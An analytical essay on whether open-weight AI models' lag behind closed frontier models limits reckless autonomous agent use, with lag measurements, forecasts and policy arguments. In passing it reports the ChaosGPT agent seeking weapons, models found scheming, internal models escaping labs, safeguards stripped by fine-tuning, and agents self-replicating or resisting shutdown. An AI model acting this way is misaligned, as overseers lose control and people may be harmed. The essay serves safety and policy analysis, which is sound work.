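# The capability lag of open-weight AI models as a limit on reckless autonomous use

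## What is the argument that lagging open-weight models limit reckless use of AI agents?

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A closed model is available only through its developer's own services or those of licensed partners. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, and most of the leading American ones are closed. Open-weight models tend to reach a given test score some time after a closed model first does, and this delay is called the lag.

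Some people who worry about careless use of AI find the lag reassuring. A company that sells access to a closed model can refuse or cut off the customers who take the worst risks with it. Those customers must then use open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones. If this is how it works, the riskiest experiments run on weaker models, and everyone else gets some warning before stronger models reach the people least likely to handle them well.

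The worry is mostly about agents. An agent is a model inside a harness, software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act without a person prompting each step. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a web search or code to run, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model reports success or someone stops it. Reckless deployment means giving an agent broad goals, access or resources with little oversight, whether or not the person deploying it intends harm.

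In an early case, in April 2023, somebody modified the open-source harness Auto-GPT about a week after its release and called the result ChaosGPT. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the user gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and ran it in "continuous" mode, so that it would keep going until it had finished. The agent googled the most destructive weapons, settled on the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and recruited a second agent to do more research. The second agent responded that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to persuade it, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice wrote its report, ChaosGPT had affected the outside world only by posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

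The stated goals were extremely harmful, but the user posted the whole thing on YouTube and seems to have wanted attention rather than to kill anyone. The user was reckless in letting an agent that could access the web and run code pursue such goals with no stopping point.

ChaosGPT comes up in arguments about open models, but it ran on a closed one. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes a modified Auto-GPT running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, the interface outside programs use to call the company's models. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, reports that the video's own description also mentioned the official OpenAI API. Only Auto-GPT, the harness around the model, was open. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the harmless outcome to the agent's lack of "both the intelligence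 and the means" to operate dangerous weapons, and warned that once someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it. None of the three accounts mentions OpenAI intervening. So this user did not need an open-weight model, and the agent's limited capability prevented harm.

### What publishing the weights gives up

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor what customers do, because every request passes through its machines. It can also ban accounts, patch the model or add a filter when a new kind of abuse appears, and withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are public, nobody can do any of this to the copies users hold.

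*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the safeguards Anthropic applies to its closed model Claude would still work on an open-weight model. Users can remove the refusals a developer has trained into a model by fine-tuning it (a further round of training, usually short). Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can also leave off the classifiers, separate programs that scan its output for things like bioweapon instructions. Bans require accounts, but anybody can download open weights anonymously.

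The contrast is sharpest for self-hosting, where users run the model on hardware that they own or rent directly. Many people instead buy access from an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and could also monitor and ban users. A provider that can stop somebody may still not do so, as ChaosGPT suggests.

### The premises, and what each is for

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

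1. Closed providers restrain the most reckless uses of their models.
2. Users beyond the providers' reach therefore run open-weight models.
3. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a year or more.
4. The trailing models stay below the dangerous-autonomy threshold (the level of capability at which an unsupervised agent could cause serious harm that is hard to stop), or the rest of society is ready by the time they reach it.

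The number of premises needed depends on the conclusion. To conclude only that the boldest delegation runs on models weaker than the best, one needs premises 1 and 2 and some lag, even if it is just three weeks. This conclusion offers little reassurance, because a model weaker than the best can still be dangerous.

A more useful conclusion is that reckless users cannot at present cause serious harm that is hard to stop. This conclusion depends mainly on the first half of premise 4. If open-weight models are below the threshold, it doesn't matter today whether they are one month or three years behind. Premises 1 and 2 matter only if closed models have already crossed the threshold, because something would then have to keep reckless users from using them.

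Most people who find the lag reassuring presumably want more than that. They want things to remain all right after open-weight models cross the threshold, and for this they need every premise, including the length of time in premise 3. Say that open-weight models cross L months after closed ones. Say also that it takes d months for a developer to notice the crossing and tell the world, and P further months for the world to prepare. The argument then requires

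d + P ≤ L

If noticing the crossing and telling others takes three months, a twelve-month lag leaves nine months for preparation and a four-month lag leaves one. Preparation can start before the crossing if people see it coming, which is part of what the policy researcher Helen Toner means by an "adaptation buffer". The length of the lag is disputed. The 2026 LessWrong post assumes six to twelve months, while the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), puts any American technical advantage at "only a few months' worth" and adds that a better harness can bring a cheaper open model level with the frontier. If he is right about harnesses, comparing models alone overstates the lead.

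### A delay is not a standing gap

Even if open-weight models always lag behind the frontier, the lag protects against dangerous agents only temporarily. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time) doubles every six months, and that open-weight models follow exactly a year behind. The open-weight horizon is then always a quarter of the frontier's, but it still reaches any fixed level, such as a day's work or a month's, one year after the frontier does. The threshold for dangerous autonomy is also a fixed level, because an agent that could do serious harm does not become harmless when a better one exists.

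In an exchange that the 2026 post reprints, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, argued that more capable AI would probably guard against misuse of lagging open-weight models. He allowed that some minor lab might release an open-weight equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, but doubted it would matter much. By then, he said, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorist group using the open model to build a bioweapon. The post argues that this assumes something close to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, within about two years, and that no single country could realistically impose it. It adds that early signs of AI help with bioweapons had already appeared by February 2026, before any such superintelligences existed.

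The reply seems right about timing. A lasting gap protects people only if the stronger models are doing defensive work at scale when the weaker ones become dangerous. That is a separate assumption, which premises 1 to 3 do not establish.

Kokotajlo's terrorists are also deliberate misusers, and the argument applies to them differently than to reckless users. Someone who wants a weapon has a motive to use an open-weight model, because a closed model has reason to refuse their requests. A reckless user might give an agent their email, their bank login and an instruction to grow the business, none of which is forbidden. The danger comes from how much access the agent has and how seldom anyone checks on it, and the provider may not see much of this because it happens on the user's own machine. This user has no particular reason to leave the closed provider, and may well prefer the strongest model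 on sale. Premise 2 therefore fits misuse better than recklessness. Evidence about misuse still helps with the parts of the argument that apply to both, such as whether safeguards survive the release of weights, but it cannot show which models careless people choose.

### "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem"

The same LessWrong author had already heard a version of the argument from specialists. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, from early 2025, describes a week in August 2024 at the Constellation research centre, where he talked to researchers working on the control problem, or how to keep powerful AI systems under human control. Nearly all of their work concerned models inside frontier labs. When he asked several of them whether open models were also a major source of this risk, they were generally much less concerned. The most common reason they gave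 was that loss-of-control problems would almost certainly appear first in the more capable closed models, and the capability gap would then give the world time to deal with open ones.

He called this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" and, from his impression after a week of conversations, took some version of it to be the majority view. His summary assumes more than the two steps do. In it, labs see the danger and then stop releasing open models, by choice or because they are forced to, so dangerous models never become available outside the labs. Premise 4 is weaker, since society could be ready for such models without having prevented their release.

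He raises four objections:

- **Labs might not tell anyone.** They have become more secretive and more interested in profit. Anthropic's commitments, which he thought probably the strongest on disclosure, covered only summaries of evaluations and safeguards for models it had deployed, not for models still in development.
- **Nobody has agreed what would count as an alarm.** Experiments had already found leading models scheming, that is, covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Researchers disagreed about whether to worry, and top policymakers showed almost no concern. He cites Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on AI control, who had watched people fail to agree on what the text of a California AI bill said and doubted that they would do better with evidence of misalignment.
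- **Other developers would carry on.** Mark Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that open models should be safer even against unintended harms such as self-replication, because more people can inspect them. DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba took similar stances. One developer is enough, since a single powerful open model exposes the world to roughly the same risk as if every model of its class were open.
- **Governments have not promised to step in.** The same California bill, SB-1047, made fairly modest demands of open models and still met fierce opposition from industry. A national rule would not be enough either, because developers could move abroad.

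The first two objections concern d in the inequality above. If labs keep quiet, or speak up and nobody agrees that the news is alarming, the lag passes with no preparation under way. These two objections are the most damaging because they apply however society plans to use the time. The third and fourth show that releases will probably not stop. That defeats the position as he defines it, but not the milder hope that defences will be in place when the models arrive.

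Some of this has changed since early 2025. The August 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* ran under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic", so at least some failures of control inside labs do become public. It also mentions reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which is more than he could point to then, though it is not a commitment to a ban. He seems to have been right on the third objection. That same month, Schneier cited Kimi K3, a free and open model newly released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a rival to its American competitors.

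A comment under the 2025 post also bears on premise 4. The commenter, who works on safety techniques for AI developers, argued that it helps if the more powerful developers have their models under control even when others do not, because the controlled models can defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. This argument is similar to Kokotajlo's view but more modest. It does not require superintelligence, though it does require the defenders to stay ahead.

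In the other reply, the commenter challenged the premise, because open-weight models can gain abilities after release. Meta published Llama-3-405B in July 2024. By February 2025, the commenter noted, anyone could cheaply fine-tune it on about a thousand examples of step-by-step reasoning to make it a reasoning model, which had not been possible at release. A model that tests below the threshold on release day may therefore cross it later, with no new release to block and no way to recall the copies.

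### Capability and power

Another reason for calm concerns an agent's access rather than its capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give it in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and expect capabilities to keep growing while people and institutions decide how much power AI systems get. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone lets it near consequential decisions. Reckless users skip that step, so the argument is least reassuring about them, although a hobbyist can give an agent only the access that a hobbyist has. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an agent that escapes from an "inconspicuous deployer" and copies itself, but they class that as a speculative risk and look for protection downstream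 of the model, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure. They do not make the lag argument themselves. They reject policies that try to confine powerful AI to a few actors, cautiously favour open releases, and treat the sudden spread of a capability through an open-weight model as a shock that society should be able to absorb. If they are right about the downstream defences, the second half of premise 4 could hold even with a very short lag. They concede, though, that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever arrives.

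## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Premise 3 of the argument is that the lag is a year or more. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten months. Much of that spread comes from people using "the gap" to mean different measurements.

### Lags and gaps

Take an open-weight model whose weights came out on date D, with a score of S on some test. Then look back for T, the first date on which a closed model that the public could use scored S or more. The lag is

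lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Only 23 of 324 open models count, because the other 301 did not beat every open model before them. On 17 June 2026 the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 51. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

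The capability gap on the same day was 9 points, since the strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The formula measures the lag between an open model and the closed model it has caught up with, so nobody can compute the lag for Fable 5's level until an open model reaches it. The 3.4-month lag therefore does not imply that open models would match Fable 5 in another 3.4 months.

Scores on a single test are a poor basis for comparisons over several years. In early 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that OpenAI's o1 was 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 29 points ahead on a set of competition mathematics problems. These gaps are hard to compare with each other, and harder to compare with results from 2023 or 2026. Once every leading model scores near 100% on a test, the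 test no longer distinguishes between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around this. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. The method gives each AI model a single capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty B and a slope a, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. With a steeper slope, a small gain in capability raises the score more. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can estimate which benchmarks are harder. This puts a model from 2023 on the same scale as one from 2026, even if no single test suits both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that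 evaluates AI agents.

Converting a gap in points to a lag in months requires the speed of the frontier:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

An 8-point capability gap is a lag of eight months if closed models gain one point a month, but only four months if they gain two. So the lag can halve without any open model getting closer to the frontier in capability. When a company releases a better closed model, the capability gap widens immediately, while the lag of the best open model keeps growing by one day per day until somebody releases a better open one.

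### The estimates since 2024

A one-year lag was a fair description not long ago. In 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch study whose lead researcher, Ben Cottier, put the best open models about one year behind the best closed ones. The premise may come from that estimate.

Epoch AI's later estimates of the lag are much shorter. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at 3 months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and the average gap at 7 points. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at 4 months and the gap at 8 points. If five points still meant a doubling of the time horizon, 8 points would mean that the best closed agents could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight agents could.

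The increase in the estimated lag from 3 months to 4 is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The earlier estimate's interval easily covers both figures, and the method changed. The October estimate averaged the gap between the open and closed curves across score levels, while the May estimate measured the gap for each calendar day.

Both estimates also favor open models, because they count an open model as having caught up when it is not significantly worse. For the May figure, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Six months also fits better with the eight-point gap, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released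 those two models eight and a half months apart.

ECI data can also overstate the lag, because a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and scores for new open models are sometimes delayed. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and had no score in the May data. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb puts it only 2.2 months behind the frontier, the smallest lag recorded on that index.

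Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has newer results for two skills. Open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly in September 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. A self-described advocate of open models, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, likewise thinks the gap is holding steady at about six months.

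Others think the gap is closing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took in each to match the closed model that began it. They conclude that this time halves with every era. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the current, agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

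That trend rests on three points, and the newest depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts consider it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks, and an open model took six months to surpass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a halving.

Extrapolating these lines has already gone wrong once. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to predict when the lag would reach zero. The predicted date has passed, and a measurement is available for it.

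### The position on 3 December 2026

The measurement comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index instead of the company's Intelligence Index, because the tests inside the Intelligence Index change from version to version. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April, but by June the highest score for any open model was only 51, on a newer version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index is based on item response theory, a family of statistical methods that jointly estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers. The index is closely related to the ECI.

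On 3 December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level on 1 September, and Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so Kimi was 64 days behind on release. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, with 323 points. It was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December, and 177 days behind on 3 December.

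The growth from 64 days to 93 shows why release-day lags make open models look closer than they usually are. They catch the lag at its lowest point. If an open model comes out ℓ days behind and stays the best open model for G days, its lag averages

ℓ + G/2

and reaches ℓ + G just before its successor arrives. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps its lead for 120 days. A user who relies on the best open model will then be 124 days behind on average and 184 days behind at the end, though the chart will still show a dot at 64.

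Raschka puts the release-day lags of earlier flagships at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. All of these lags need the same kind of upward correction, and its size depends on how long each model led.

### One model, 16 months behind and 71 days behind

In 2024, TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match GPT-4. Raschka's figure for the same model is 71 days, though both figures can be right.

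Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That figure measures the time from GPT-4's release until an open model matched it. Raschka instead starts from Llama and looks back for the first closed model that was as good. Llama was better than the original GPT-4, so the first match is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024.

The measured lag also depends on the index. On Epoch AI's ECI, a different open model, DeepSeek-V2, matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, before Llama 3.1 405B was released. Llama 3.1 405B also scores level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best closed model until September 2024, so there would have been no measurable gap for a few weeks.

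A single release can carry open models past many levels of capability at once. If the dangerous-autonomy threshold had been at GPT-4's level, the first open model would have crossed it about 16 months after the first closed one. If it had been at GPT-4o's level, the delay would have been 71 days. Nobody knows beforehand where in such a jump the threshold will lie. The release-day lag is the delay for the highest level the new model reaches, so it is the shortest delay for any level that model is the first open one to reach. That makes it suitable for worst-case planning but too pessimistic as a forecast of the typical delay.

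### Public and private tests

A given score probably doesn't mean the same thing for an open model as for a closed one, though the figures so far assume it does. Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them by accident or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. The questions in a private benchmark are not public. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. It adds that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

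A 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. It set thresholds about every five percentage points on each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Across about 110 such crossings, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If the private figures are right, public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since, contrary to the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

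WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, shows some of the longest lags. Models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and the best of five successive attempts in each run counts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a report on its results from the summer of 2025, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. They had still not caught up with o1 about 11 months after OpenAI released the preview version.

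There are three answers to how long open models took to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Raschka gives 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, which is exactly the time between its release and that of o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues give 8.5 months, counting to DeepSeek's release of an improved R1. On WeirdML, open models had still not caught up after 11 months. The release dates are not in dispute, so the answers differ only because they use different standards for being as good as o1.

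The private results have problems of their own, and most of them exaggerate the lag:

- **Faulty hosting.** People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to the developer of an open Chinese model, so they often use third-party hosts that promise not to keep the data. Bugs on those hosts can make a model perform slightly worse than it should, and the tester may not notice.
- **Leaks to closed developers.** OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and companies running closed models have seen part of the ARC-AGI puzzles through their own interfaces. If this raised closed scores, it started the clock too early.
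- **Luck.** Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a fluke high score.

These probably don't account for the whole difference, though they may account for some of it. Private tests are probably also the better guide to what an agent does when given an open-ended job, because the job won't resemble a published exam question. Cloutier and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence for this. They report that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of benchmarks, but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around the model.

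### Models that the labs have not released

These lags are measured from when a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They count 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable 5. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, Llama 3.1 405B was about 23 months behind rather than 16.

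Whether to include the time before a closed model's release depends on how the lag is being used. Reckless customers cannot use a closed model before it is on sale, so the public frontier is the right starting point for comparing what different users can access. For measuring how long society has to prepare, the lag could be counted from when the company first sees what its model can do. Outsiders benefit from those extra months only if the company tells them what it has found.

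Unreleased models can also distort the measured lag. Epoch AI points out that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If labs hold back more of their best models, the public frontier advances more slowly and open models appear to be catching up, even though they may be falling further behind the best model in existence.

### Does "a year or more" hold?

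Every 2026 measure puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the public frontier. The longest estimate, from private benchmarks, is eight to ten months. The ECI gives four to six months, depending on the matching rule, and the best open model on the Progress Index was three months behind in December. Amazon Ergo trails the best Chinese model but was only about six months behind the frontier. People limited to models that fit on a home graphics card wait longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they too got frontier performance within a year.

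Adding a pre-release delay like that of Mythos to the private-benchmark lag gives roughly 12 to 14 months, which is long enough to support the premise of a one-year lag. This total would be a weak basis for reassurance because it uses the longest available lag estimate and assumes that a lab announces a dangerous capability as soon as training ends.

The premise is better restated as a lag of three to ten months, more likely in the upper part of that range for unfamiliar, open-ended work. The three-month figure is either an average or a measurement taken some weeks after release, and a single strong release can cut the lag to about two months. If noticing and announcing a dangerous capability again takes three months, that leaves up to seven months to prepare with a ten-month lag and no time with a three-month lag.

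## What does a delay of a few months prevent?

The length of the lag does not by itself show how much less open-weight agents can do than closed ones. That also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If open models follow the closed models' path some months later, the closed models' lead is whatever they have gained in those months. When time horizons double at a steady rate,

frontier's lead = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

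The lead here is a ratio: the best closed model's horizon divided by the best open model's.

In 2024, one year was a fair estimate of the lag, and METR's original trend had horizons doubling about every seven months. Those figures give a ratio of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, so the best closed agents could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as the best open agents could. With a lag of seven months and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, so the open agents are no closer to the frontier in task length even though the lag is five months shorter. A four-month lag with the same four-month doubling time gives a ratio of 2.

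The pace is hard to pin down. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks matters too, because the figure for the period since 2023 had been 165 days before METR revised its task suite. Combining METR's three current figures with lags of three to ten months gives these leads:

| Lag | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
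|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 months | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11 |

The frontier may have sped up again since then. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would halve and the lead at any given lag would be squared. A four-month lag that used to give a twofold lead would then give a fourfold one, or between 2.5-fold and eightfold across METR's range.

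Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The estimate also includes unreleased models. The AI commentator Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. So the older doubling times may still be the right ones for comparing what different users can get.

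Even when the frontier has a lead of 2, open agents can complete some tasks longer than half its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with half that horizon would also complete some of these tasks, and a user who doesn't mind failures can keep trying. The horizon also doesn't limit running time, since a harness will keep an agent going for days if nobody stops it.

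METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they exaggerate both how long a task AI can handle and how quickly that length is growing. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If horizons on real work double every seven months, a seven-month lag gives a lead of a factor of 2 instead of 3.4. But the lag seems to be longer on unfamiliar work, at eight to ten months on private benchmarks. This partly offsets the slower growth, since a ten-month lag gives a factor of 2.7.

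### Mozilla's estimate

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open AI, has fitted trends to METR's data for open-weight and closed models. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months and a lead of 1.74.

The second number seems to be calculated from the first. Mozilla puts the closed models' doubling time at 5.5 months, and 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. If that is how Mozilla got it, the lead is a conversion of the lag and not a separate measurement of what open agents can do. The lead also depends heavily on the doubling time, and Mozilla's 5.5 months is close to a METR figure of 165 days that METR has since replaced. With METR's newer figure of 131 days, the same lag gives a lead of 2.0, and with 89 days it gives 2.9.

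The lag estimate is based on few open models. As of August 2026, the last open-weight model in METR's log was Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. Before that, METR had tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models and gpt-oss-120b. A fit to this data therefore cannot include the open models that led in 2026. The estimates for open and closed models also may not be comparable, because METR's comparison of its old and new task suites lists new estimates only for closed models. If Mozilla used old estimates for the open models, part of the closed models' lead could come from the change of tasks, which alone raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%.

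Time horizon estimates for the most capable closed models are uncertain. Mozilla uses about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound.

Mozilla also estimates that the open models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, a 1.74-fold lead would disappear in about eleven months. That is hard to reconcile with the private benchmarks, where the lag has grown since early 2025. A handful of open models, the newest about a year old, is too little data to settle which trend is right. It is reasonable to read Mozilla's lag as a roughly twofold lead, but 1.74 is more precise than the data justify.

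### Crossing a fixed threshold

Against a fixed danger such as the dangerous-autonomy threshold, even a large lead gives no lasting protection: if the frontier crosses at time T, open-weight models still cross at T + lag. Faster progress can shorten that delay. The earlier formula, turned around, is

lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier's lead)

The lead might stay constant, perhaps because open-weight developers always have about the same fraction of the leaders' computing power. Open-weight models would then take seven months to make up a 3.4-fold lead if horizons double every four months, but only three and a half if horizons double every two. Faster progress would therefore bring T forward and also shorten the wait after it. If the lag in months stays constant instead, faster progress widens the lead but doesn't change the wait.

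The lag was twelve months when the doubling time was seven months, and seven months when the doubling time was four, so the lead stayed at about 1.7 doublings. This is thin evidence, since the two lags come from different methods and tests, but it is a reason not to assume that today's lag will last until models approach the threshold. People need calendar months to train staff or replace old software, and a large capability ratio between two models doesn't guarantee them that time.

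### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how leading developers can keep their lead even as dangerous capabilities spread. It starts from compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on computing power for training. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

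Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford to reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers build a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit too, and move on to capabilities that nobody else has.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a "Capability X" that no one can afford at first. A large investor gets it, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the large investor has capabilities far beyond X. If X is dangerous, the individual can still use it, even though the investor has better models.

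Their figures allow a rough estimate of the wait. Chips for machine learning doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given classifier about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget therefore needs 3.3 halvings, or about 22 months, to match what the leader had at the start. With a hundredth of the budget, the wait is about 44 months. These durations are for image recognition and don't carry over to language models, but if language model costs also fall at a steady rate, a leader would still have to raise its spending advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold to double the wait.

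This simple version of the model assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, and open weights remove that restriction. When the company with the moderate budget reaches Capability X and publishes the weights, the individual gets X on the same day and pays only to run it. How long everyone waits then depends on when the best-funded developer willing to publish reaches X. Leaders can lengthen the wait by investing more or keeping their algorithms secret, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to do both.

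### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that if a capability is going to spread anyway, what matters is how people use the time before it does. The essay opposes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users indefinitely.

Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in AI policy. A frontier target is whichever models are currently the best. Only a few companies have computing clusters large enough to train them, so a government knows where to look. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. A model with that ability may need a world-class cluster at first, but a couple of years later the ability is often available on a high-end gaming chip, so controlling it means watching more and more people. She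 compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil.

The dangerous-autonomy threshold is a fixed capability in this sense. For such capabilities Toner recommends treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what is coming and can prepare:

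buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Delaying wide availability lengthens the buffer, and Toner values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models closed while open equivalents follow months or years later. Forecasting the capability sooner also lengthens the buffer, and can make it much longer than the lag. If open models are four months behind and a lab predicts a capability a year before its own models have it, the buffer is sixteen months. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

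She is not confident that the buffer will always be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

She also says her argument does not cover loss of control. People have long dealt with new technologies that give bad actors better tools, and they have usually adapted over time. But they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that they would adapt to those.

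Reckless deployment includes some cases on each side of that line. Companies already know how to use backups and restricted permissions to limit the damage from an agent that deletes a database or emails a customer list to strangers. Toner leaves out agents that copy themselves to other machines and resist being shut down. The fourth premise of the lag argument concerns serious harm that is hard to stop, which is closer to the second case. Toner's account of how to use the delay is the best developed, but it gives the least support to this premise, which is the part of the argument most in need of it.

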